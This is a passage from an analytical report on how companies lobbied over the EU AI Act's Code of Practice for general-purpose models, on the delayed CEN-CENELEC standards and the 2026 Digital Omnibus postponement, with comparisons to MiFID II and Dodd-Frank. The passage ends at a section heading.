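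These organisations met the chairs in working groups and in crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance on the online platform Slido and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During the meeting they could not type comments or unmute themselves, only react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, who wanted to find allies, asked for a list of the individual participants but never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, they heard then that only minor changes were still possible.

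The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the second draft, in which the chairs listed provider workshops among the main features of the process. Nobody disputes that the workshops took place, only whether they were justified.

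The meetings with providers had a practical justification, because providers know how they train and test their models. Experts who never spoke to them might have written requirements that nobody could meet. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. But a company that explains why a measure is difficult is also arguing for a weaker one, and without minutes the other participants could not respond to those arguments.

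In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained of the opposite imbalance, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right by headcount, since the companies on the workshop list made up less than a tenth of the approved organisations. Having more organisations helps when participants vote on questions, as they did on Slido, but it matters much less in a closed workshop, or when one side can assign a whole policy team to a draft and the other has one or two people for the entire process.

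Access became less transparent towards the end. After 30 March the chairs worked on the final text in private. On 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access at this stage. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report that experts from the working groups told them the Commission had been open at the start but became much less so around the third draft.

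Some participants from outside industry praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

### The complaint about the Commission's consultants

The AI Office hired three organisations to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and it received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business,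 Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

According to people who dealt with them, the consultants handled communications, collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising is the sensitive task, because anyone who condenses hundreds of submissions influences which arguments a busy chair notices. However, Corporate Europe Observatory gave no example of a slanted summary.

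EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion in applying this rule and that ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. He still thought these ties could be a political problem.

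*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June 2025 that campaign groups including Corporate Europe Observatory were about to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission published the Code five weeks later. The article does not report a ruling on the complaint, and the Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot annul a contract or a code. On this evidence, the consultants' ties are well established, but the conflict of interest is an allegation.

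### What the companies asked for

Companies that lobby Germany's parliament or federal government file their papers in a public register, which shows what they told officials about the drafts. The entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) lists Google Germany GmbH as the registrant of six papers on the Code, sent between October 2024 and February 2025. Microsoft Deutschland GmbH filed seven under the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), which covers the AI Act as a whole.

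Google sent its two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* to the German Finance Ministry on 17 February 2025. It argued that the code's second draft went far beyond the Act and revived ideas that lawmakers had debated and rejected. Google wanted to report the size of its models in broad bands instead of exact parameter counts, and to be required to make only "reasonable efforts" to check datasets and respect website owners' refusals. It also opposed mandatory risk assessments by third parties. Google told the ministry that "members of civil society" led the working groups. The same day, it sent members of parliament a one-page German paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, which more accurately described the same people as academic experts.

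Developers also lobbied together. Google Germany filed the seven-page *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, marked confidential, on behalf of several providers that it did not name. The paper went to the Ministry for Digital and Transport on 25 February, six weeks after the deadline for written comments and two weeks before the third draft. Member states had a say in approving the Code through their representatives on the AI Board, so lobbying a national ministry was a second way to influence the text.

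The companies wanted the chairs to:

- remove large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks
- delete the copyright measures on third-party datasets and on lawful access to content
- make external evaluation optional and limit evaluators to an API
- delete two measures on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it
- replace six-monthly repeat evaluations with ones that follow a material change to the model.

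They called the access that the draft gave outside evaluators "a red line".

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to argue for demoting discrimination, and inferred that the two competitors had coordinated their positions. The joint paper supports that inference and helps explain the shared wording, since companies that endorse a common text will naturally repeat it. Microsoft's own two-page paper on the second draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, repeats the joint paper's sentence on technical documentation word for word. Joint lobbying is lawful and ordinary, but it meant that an official who received several papers was reading the same argument repeatedly.

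In February the companies wrote that the risk of discrimination depended heavily on how someone deployed a system and was hard to measure in the model alone. In April, after the chairs had demoted discrimination, Microsoft made the same point about "harmful manipulation" in nearly the same words in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. This reasoning would apply to almost any social harm, because such harms nearly always depend on how people use a model. Accepting it in full would leave a list mainly of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

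Trade associations took a similar position. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter. Twelve digital associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Trade associations sounded more satisfied with the final Code in July. Bitkom (2025), the German digital association, found it simpler than the early drafts and closer to the statute, and BSA (2025), which represents software companies including Microsoft, welcomed better protection of trade secrets.

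Other participants lobbied in the opposite direction. The digital rights group CDT wanted a broader definition of the discrimination risk (CDT, 2024). It asked the chairs to drop "large-scale", because the term could lead providers to neglect small minorities, and "illegal", because nobody yet knew how discrimination law would apply to these models.

### The American government's letter

In late April 2025 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the US Mission to the EU had sent a letter objecting to the Code. Bloomberg, as cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that the Mission called the Code too burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. In February, Vice-President JD Vance had warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI, and President Trump had threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies.

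The letter came after the third draft, so it cannot have caused the concessions in that draft, though the February threats could have contributed to them. The letter's effect on the final text is uncertain. The chairs removed several requirements between March and July, but they kept external evaluation, which American companies had opposed since the winter.

### Three provisions from the first draft to the final Code

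| | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Copyright checks on third-party datasets | External evaluation of models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | A listed systemic risk | Reasonable due diligence before a contract for data | Assessment by independent experts |
| Second draft | Still listed, though the chairs asked whether to remove it | Due diligence, plus efforts to obtain assurances about private datasets | A commitment, with deep access for evaluators |
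| Third draft | Moved to a list of risks for "potential consideration" | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers had obeyed robots.txt | Required before and after release |
| Final Code | Not named, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights | No separate check | Required, unless the model is similarly safe to a compliant one |
| The companies' request | Remove it from the list | Delete the measure | Make it optional |

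Discrimination began as one of six listed systemic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Torchio and Goodger suggest that the chairs had already made it optional in the second draft, but companies asked in February 2025 for it to be taken off the mandatory list, which shows that it was still there. The third draft required a provider to examine discrimination only if the provider itself judged the risk to be reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

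Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested against the decision in a letter, saying that checks on fundamental rights had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the working groups, made the same complaint.

The chairs then dropped the list of optional risks, a change Torchio and Goodger welcomed. Under the final text, signatories must work out for themselves which risks, including those to fundamental rights and public safety, are systemic. They must always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation stayed among the four although Microsoft had asked for it to be demoted. Discrimination did not return to the named risks,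 so the optional list's critics recovered only part of what they had lost.

On copyright, the second draft moved away from what the companies wanted, but the third draft and the final Code moved towards it. Developers train models partly on pages they collect with web crawlers and partly on datasets that others have compiled. Under the first draft, as quoted by Communia (2024), an association that campaigns for the public domain, signatories had to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for a dataset. Under the second, they also had to try to obtain assurances from the suppliers of private datasets, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*.

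*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) reduced this to a single inquiry. Signatories would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Looking at the supplier's website could be enough, and nobody had to check individual works. A supplier that had bought or copied its material without crawling the web could fall outside the inquiry.

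The final copyright chapter has no separate measure on third-party datasets. Torchio and Goodger write that the rules on crawling reach such datasets, but they also criticise the chapter for covering essentially only crawled data. The two statements are consistent if the first refers to crawling that someone else does on the signatory's behalf, which the chapter covers.

The chairs, however, kept the requirement for external evaluation. Microsoft had asked them again in April to encourage outside assessment instead of requiring it, and pointed to a recital of the Act that lets providers choose internal or external testing. It added that there were few qualified assessors and no agreed way to judge their work. According to Torchio and Goodger, evaluators must also get free access to the most capable version of the model. The exception for models that are "similarly safe" to compliant ones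 could become large, but Torchio and Goodger expect companies to want each new release to look different from the last, which would make the exception harder to use.

### How far lobbying explains the changes

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code. Its main evidence is that changes the companies asked for appeared in the next draft. The register confirms that they made the requests. It is harder to establish whether the requests caused the changes, and the answer seems to differ between provisions.

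The companies wrote in the joint paper that the chairs had themselves raised the possibility of removing discrimination from the list, in the open questions of the feedback form. The chairs may already have been leaning towards removing it, or they may have wanted a pretext for a decision that a provider had urged on them earlier. The other answers to that question would help show which explanation is right. If most respondents wanted to keep discrimination on the list and the chairs removed it anyway, company influence would be a much more likely explanation.

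Each side also had a legal argument. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This supports the companies, because quite simple software can produce biased decisions about jobs or benefits. But the same definition mentions foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, which supports their critics. The chairs could have reached either result by reading the Act in good faith.

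Like technology companies, Communia (2025), which argues for users' rights, objected to some of the copyright measures. It considered them too broad and reported that the measure on lawful access had met some of the strongest opposition in the second round. Even so, the case that companies influenced the code is stronger on copyright. A non-profit representative told the investigators that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". If that is accurate, companies pushed hardest on the subject where they gained most, as one would expect if pressure worked. But this is a single anonymous comment, and the companies did describe evaluators' access as a red line.

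The third draft still required signatories to prohibit copyright-infringing uses of a model in their terms and conditions, except for open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore overstated the retreat on copyright when it wrote that this prohibition had turned into reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output, since the draft contains both. The companies also failed to get "best efforts" replaced with "reasonable efforts" in the measure on other machine-readable refusals, and signatories still had to name a contact person for copyright complaints, which the companies had considered pointless.

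The final text shows the same mixture. The chairs dropped the adequacy assessments that Microsoft had called premature and misleading, but they kept requirements to publish safety information, though the companies had wanted to cut these requirements back. They also removed the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The companies had not asked for that in the joint paper, nor had Microsoft in its February and April papers. They may have asked elsewhere, but a draft can also become weaker for other reasons, such as a wish to shorten it or to avoid repeating existing law.

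Officials may also have wanted a lighter Code for political reasons, whatever the companies wrote about individual measures. In March 2025, Kutterer and Karathanasis wrote in *The AI Act's GPAI Code Hidden Policy Choices* that conflicting interests and growing political pressure were overshadowing the debate. The Commission had made competitiveness a priority and was cutting regulation in other fields. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, promised in February that the Code would create no "extra burden", a week after Meta and Google had criticised it. But the companies had helped to create this political pressure, so the two explanations overlap.

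Torchio and Goodger judged the code more favourably in September 2025, when they could read the final text. They called it "an acceptable compromise" and thought the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully. They still agreed that the chairs had made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months, and based their account of industry's privileged access partly on the campaign groups' report. They differed mainly in giving credit for what remained in the text.

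Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. The Code is weaker than its second draft on discrimination and third-party data. But if the second draft asked for more than the Act did, as the companies maintained, some of the cuts only brought it back in line with the Act. Google still objected to "departures from EU copyright law" in its announcement that it would sign, so it did not think the chairs had cut enough. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the campaign groups made. Companies probably helped weaken the copyright measures and may have been decisive on discrimination, but they could not dictate the text.

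### Why a voluntary code gives companies leverage

A provider that dislikes a regulation can only obey it, challenge it or leave the market, but it can also refuse to sign a voluntary code. If cost is all that matters, a provider will sign the Code when following it costs less than proving compliance by other means. The cost of proving compliance by other means includes legal advice, extra questions from the AI Office and the risk that the Office rejects the provider's approach.

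In a hypothetical example, signing the code is worth €10 million to a provider, and following the current draft would cost it €12 million. Chairs who want its signature must remove requirements that cost at least €2 million. But they do not know how much signing is worth to the provider, which has an incentive to understate the figure. If it persuades them that the figure is only €7 million, they will remove €5 million of requirements. A company can therefore win concessions by threatening not to sign, even if it would have signed a stricter text.

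Meta's chief lobbyist said publicly early in 2025 that the company would not sign the Code without significant changes, and Google also publicly cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed away, so the drafters would offer "enough to get them to sign". Few companies train models above the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter would have achieved little if most of them had refused to sign.

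Other participants could make no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, and the drafting continued. Other groups stayed because they feared that leaving would make the text even weaker, although they worried that their presence gave it legitimacy.

The companies' leverage had limits too. Companies that don't sign the Code must still meet the Act's obligations, and the Commission could have imposed common rules if the Code had failed. The AI Office could also make signing more attractive by promising signatories a more lenient approach, which it did after the Code was published. The chairs evidently did not try to satisfy everyone, since Meta refused to sign, as it had threatened, while most of the other large Western providers signed.

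The AI Office is due to review the Code by 2027, which could restart the same bargaining. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider whose alternative to the Code proves inadequate. This makes refusing to sign riskier, so providers should win fewer concessions by threatening to withdraw than they did in 2025.

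## Late technical standards and the postponement of the high-risk rules

The experts who drafted the Code of practice missed their deadline by ten weeks but still finished before the duties for general-purpose models began. The technical standards for high-risk systems were delayed much longer. The Commission wanted them by April 2025, but by October 2026 only one was ready. By then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules. Companies had campaigned for the postponement, and some people involved in the drafting suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the standards down.

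### How a harmonised standard is made

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the AI Act's harmonised standards. They were free to refuse but accepted. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts in its five working groups draft the standards and seek consensus on them. National bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR appoint these experts, who represent themselves and their employers in the working groups, not their countries.

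When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote, each taking a position agreed in its own "mirror committee". If they approve the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it, and the Commission checks it against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. Parliament or a member state can still object after the citation, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw it.

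The European Commission follows the drafting but does not take part in it. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its officials attended JTC 21 as observers. The Commission's checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to contain reproducible tests. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

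### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) counted 143 people, most of them found on LinkedIn, where they said they belonged to the committee or others described them as members. The remaining few came from conference profiles and similar pages.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
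| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives, about 13 people, worked for American firms. They made up about one in eleven of everyone the researchers found, roughly the same share as civil society. The count supports the claim that business was the largest group on the committee, but the evidence that American technology companies dominated it comes from interviews, not from the count.

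The researchers acknowledged that their list was incomplete but saw no reason to expect a bias. But it could overrepresent business, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee and civil servants do not. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If none of the 57 or more missing experts worked for a company or consultancy, the business share would fall from 55% to 39% or less.

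Official statements about the membership also conflict. In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority. In February 2026 it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. It gave neither the figures nor the response rate. Both statements could be right if many of the independents are self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as business.

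Only the national bodies vote, so headcounts in the working groups matter less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that corporate interests make up 56% of the French mirror committee, 50% of the British one and 58% of the Dutch one. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations, although a head of delegation has to present the position agreed nationally.

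An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. With so few active drafters, a small organisation that attends can also have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness, though neither organisation can vote. The EU pays these two and the organisations representing consumers and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work in every field.

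The standards bodies defended their process by saying that JTC 21 had the widest participation ever seen in European AI standardisation (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They told the Ombudsman that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but they keep working documents and minutes confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about this secrecy in July 2025, separately from the complaint about the Code's consultants. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important questions about transparency remained open (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency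 and accountability*, 2026). Her inquiry concerned the Commission's supervision, so it does not settle how much companies influenced the drafts.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, a year before lawmakers adopted the AI Act, so the experts started writing them while the proposal was still changing. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission replaced the request only after the first deadline had passed. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025), asked for standards on ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, by 31 August 2025.

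That left ten weeks to finish the standards. The same decision gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could have arrived about a week before the standards were due. Nobody familiar with the drafts can have thought this schedule realistic. Missing the second deadline is therefore poor evidence that the committee worked slowly that summer.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well, with any comments held over for the next version. Their new target was the last quarter of 2026, too late for the high-risk rules, which were due to apply that August.

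The first standard to come out was EN 18286, on quality management. National bodies finished voting on it on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so it went through a formal vote despite the new shortcut. It had been published by 30 July, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. The Commission then cited it in a decision that took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). This is why the European Parliament's research service dates the standard to October.

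The public enquiry on EN 18286 began in the autumn of 2025, so the last stages took about a year. Another standard that takes as long will have to enter its enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be usable when the rules for listed uses begin in December 2027, and even then companies would have no time to apply it beforehand. Skipping the vote could save some months. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request if drafts are still unfinished.

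The Omnibus has added to the standards work. Under an amendment to Article 40, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must request further deliverables that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together. According to the recitals, the drafters should base these on harmonised standards already cited under the AI Act, but there was only one such standard in October 2026.

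### Why the standards were late

The Commission's official explanation, that the subject was technically complex and new, is plausible. Harmonised standards had previously dealt mainly with physical safety, such as the flammability of toys, and the AI Act was the first law to use them for fundamental rights. Article 9 requires the risk remaining after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but does not specify how much risk that is. Engineers can measure how often a hiring tool rejects women and men, but they have no technical method for deciding how large a difference the law should tolerate.

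Procedure also took time. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, wrote that standards get their legitimacy from consensus and from including everyone affected, but that both have limits in practice (Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*). CEN and CENELEC in effect conceded that drafting in large groups had been too slow when they handed six drafts to a small group. This change meant less discussion at the stage where civil society had been most active.

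A shortage of people probably made this worse. Experts usually pay their own travel costs, and one non-profit representative waited nine months for access to the documents. If only a handful of members write the text, adding observers does not speed up the drafting.

The delay caused by disagreement over international standards is easier to trace. ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies, already had a standard for managing AI in organisations, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it. The Commission found it unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed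 the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

Quality management was the first of the ten topics to get a standard, so the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 cannot explain why the other nine took even longer, unless it drew people away from work on them. Similar arguments may have delayed other drafts, since experts also disagreed over the ISO definition of risk, and more than a third of the standards in preparation closely resembled international ones.

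Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were delaying the work to keep standard-setting at the global level, where they are stronger. The companies did prefer international standards, and they had the means to press for them. But the organisation published no document or first-hand account of a company trying to cause delay. Pressing for ISO/IEC 42001 was also consistent with wanting to finish early, since adopting an existing standard would have been the quickest route if the Commission had accepted it. JTC 21's remit, as given in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, also includes considering international standards.

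The interviews also took place before the main campaign to postpone the Act, so they are not evidence that companies slowed the standards to win a postponement. Meeting minutes might show whether the same companies kept reopening settled points, but CEN and CENELEC do not release them. Deliberate delay remains a suspicion, but the preference for international standards is well documented and slowed the work.

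### The campaign to "stop the clock"

By June 2025 it was clear that the standards would be late, and calls to pause the Act multiplied. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Apple, urged EU leaders to suspend the Act's implementation. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also wanted a pause. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready in time.

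On 3 July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. The pause would cover the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to begin a month later. Siemens's chief executive did not sign, because he thought the demand did not go far enough. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied the next day that there would be no pause or grace period. Civil society organisations also wrote to oppose a delay.

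The Commission changed its position on 19 November, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lobbying is one possible reason. That autumn, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from companies' entries in the EU's transparency register that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta alone declared €10 million. However, these figures cover lobbying on every digital law, and the July letter came from European companies, many of them manufacturers and banks that would sell or use high-risk systems. American technology companies' budgets therefore indicate their general access rather than how much was spent to obtain the postponement.

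Between July and November, the Commission also gained a reason for postponement that did not depend on lobbying. CEN and CENELEC missed the August deadline for the standards, and in October they set a target date that fell after the high-risk rules were supposed to start. The Commission could then no longer say, as it could in July, that the standards might arrive in time. This met the condition Virkkunen had set in June.

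The companies received only part of what they had asked for. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the high-risk rules were delayed by sixteen or twelve months instead of twenty-four.

The Commission first proposed flexible dates. The rules would have begun six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or twelve months after for regulated products, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council kept only the final dates. Under the flexible version, finishing the standards sooner would have brought the duties forward, so any company on the committee that disliked the duties would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates removed that incentive, though companies may still hope that another delay will lead to another postponement. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*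 (2025) said in December that the Commission's proposal was not expected to affect the standards work in JTC 21 significantly.

### When the EU adopted the Omnibus

Secondary sources give different dates for the regulation's adoption. The European Parliament's research service writes that Parliament and the Council both adopted it on 29 May 2026. The Official Journal gives 16 June for Parliament and 29 June for the Council, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the Council's date. The research service's date may be a slip for 29 June.

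| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its negotiating position |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its own position |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the text |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts it |
| 8 July 2026 | Signature, and the regulation's official date |
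| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force |

Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) describes the earlier steps. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The package also contained the ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, so the vote does not measure support for postponement alone.

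The European Union stated in the recitals that the lack of common specifications was one reason for the new dates. But the Commission had told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning to write any, so their absence was partly its own choice. A complete set of standards would also not have solved the delay in setting up national authorities.

### Whether companies can comply without standards

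Supporters of postponement argued that companies cannot meet requirements that nobody has specified. For example, a provider of hiring software must show that its system is accurate and that its training data are suitable. It can choose a measure of bias and test the system, but the eventual standard may prescribe a different measure, and the provider would then have to repeat the tests or retrain the model. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to prepare for several outcomes, but a small one may have to guess which outcome to prepare for.

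The standards were always voluntary, which weakens this argument. A provider does not need a standard to start keeping logs, writing technical documentation or deciding which employee can overrule the system. Providers of most high-risk systems also carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they do not have to wait for an outside assessor to learn a standard. Without a standard, they mainly lack the presumption of conformity.

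The case for postponement is stronger for some duties than for others. A missing standard is a serious obstacle where compliance depends on meeting a threshold, as with accuracy or bias, but a minor one for record-keeping. Lawmakers could have postponed only the duties that depended most on missing standards, or kept every duty and suspended the fines, as they had for general-purpose models. Instead they postponed all the main requirements for high-risk systems together. That is simpler for companies to follow, but it delayed safeguards that providers already knew how to put in place.

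Even a complete set of standards might not settle how much bias is too much, the question that worries providers most. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to concentrate on process more than outcome. A future standard may therefore specify only how to look for bias.

### Who gains from a postponement

Opponents replied that postponement favours companies that did nothing. Suppose two competitors each need to spend €1 million on compliance. One pays in August 2026, the original date, and the other waits until December 2027. Discounted to August 2026 at 10% a year, the later payment costs about €119,000 less. The company that waited can also follow the finished standards from the start, while its competitor may have to redo part of the work. If the company that waited sells a system before the new date, the legacy clause may spare it most of the cost.

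Companies that bet on a postponement were right, and those that prepared for the published date spent their money early. Preparing may still win them customers who want evidence that a system is safe, and better testing can prevent expensive mistakes. But lawmakers gave them no credit for being ready, and their managers may be slower to approve the budget next time.

There is little good evidence on how many companies were in each position. In a 2024 Deloitte survey of 500 managers in Germany, just over a third felt well prepared for the Act. Managers' impressions are a weak measure of readiness, and the survey predates the campaign for a pause. To learn whether the postponement changed behaviour, researchers would have to ask the same companies about their compliance budgets before November 2025 and again after July 2026. Law firms, at least, expected companies to change their plans. For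 example, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advised businesses to update their compliance roadmaps.

Some critics of the Act were dissatisfied too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels only gave itself more time. If so, companies will face much the same burden in December 2027, and the value of the postponement depends only on how they and the authorities use the extra months.

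### What the EU did with an extra year for MiFID II

The EU had postponed a framework law for similar reasons ten years earlier. MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, was to apply from 3 January 2017. In late 2015 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) warned that it could not finish the necessary computer systems in time. It had to collect data on about 15 million financial instruments from some 300 trading venues, and could not finish designing the systems until the detailed rules were settled. In February 2016 the Commission proposed a one-year delay, which lawmakers adopted that June.

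ESMA used the year to build its database of financial instruments. The Commission and lawmakers completed the detailed rules, most of which appeared in the Official Journal on 31 March 2017, almost three months after the law's original start date. Banks and trading venues then had nine months to build their reporting systems to a known specification. Member states also got another year to write the directive into national law, but some still missed the new deadline, and the Commission later took Spain and Slovenia to court.

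The law took effect on 3 January 2018 without a second general postponement, but some parts were delayed. Two weeks earlier, ESMA had allowed a further six months for firms whose clients lacked the identification codes required for reporting trades. It also delayed until March the limits on trading outside public view, because venues had not supplied enough data.

The extra year worked fairly well because ESMA had a defined task and was responsible for finishing it. It could specify a database, pay for it and test it. The AI standards depend on volunteers from competing companies and countries agreeing on questions such as how much bias is acceptable, and more time does not make them agree. The Commission could do more to force a result by writing common specifications itself. If it waits until late 2027 to decide that the standards are inadequate, companies will again have a statutory deadline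 but no finished rules to prepare for.

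## How US banks acted while the Dodd-Frank rules were being written

After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, American banks spent several years under a framework law whose detailed rules were still being written. The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010, restricted trading by banks, set new conditions for mortgages and reorganised the derivatives market. Congress left federal agencies to write most of the detailed rules. Economists have since measured how banks lobbied over those rules and changed their business while they waited.

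Sources count the rules differently. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, cites a congressional count of 148 provisions that require agencies to make rules and 182 that permit it. An opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams (2013) put the total at 398 rules and reported that agencies had written only 38% of them nearly three years after the Act was signed. Not all of the rest were overdue, because the Act did not set a deadline for every rule. But many deadlines came early, with 108 rules due in the summer of 2011, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Lobbyists swarm agencies as Dodd-Frank is implemented* (2011). Regulators proposed a rule on executive pay just before its deadline that year and had not finalised it almost a decade later.

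### How American agencies write rules

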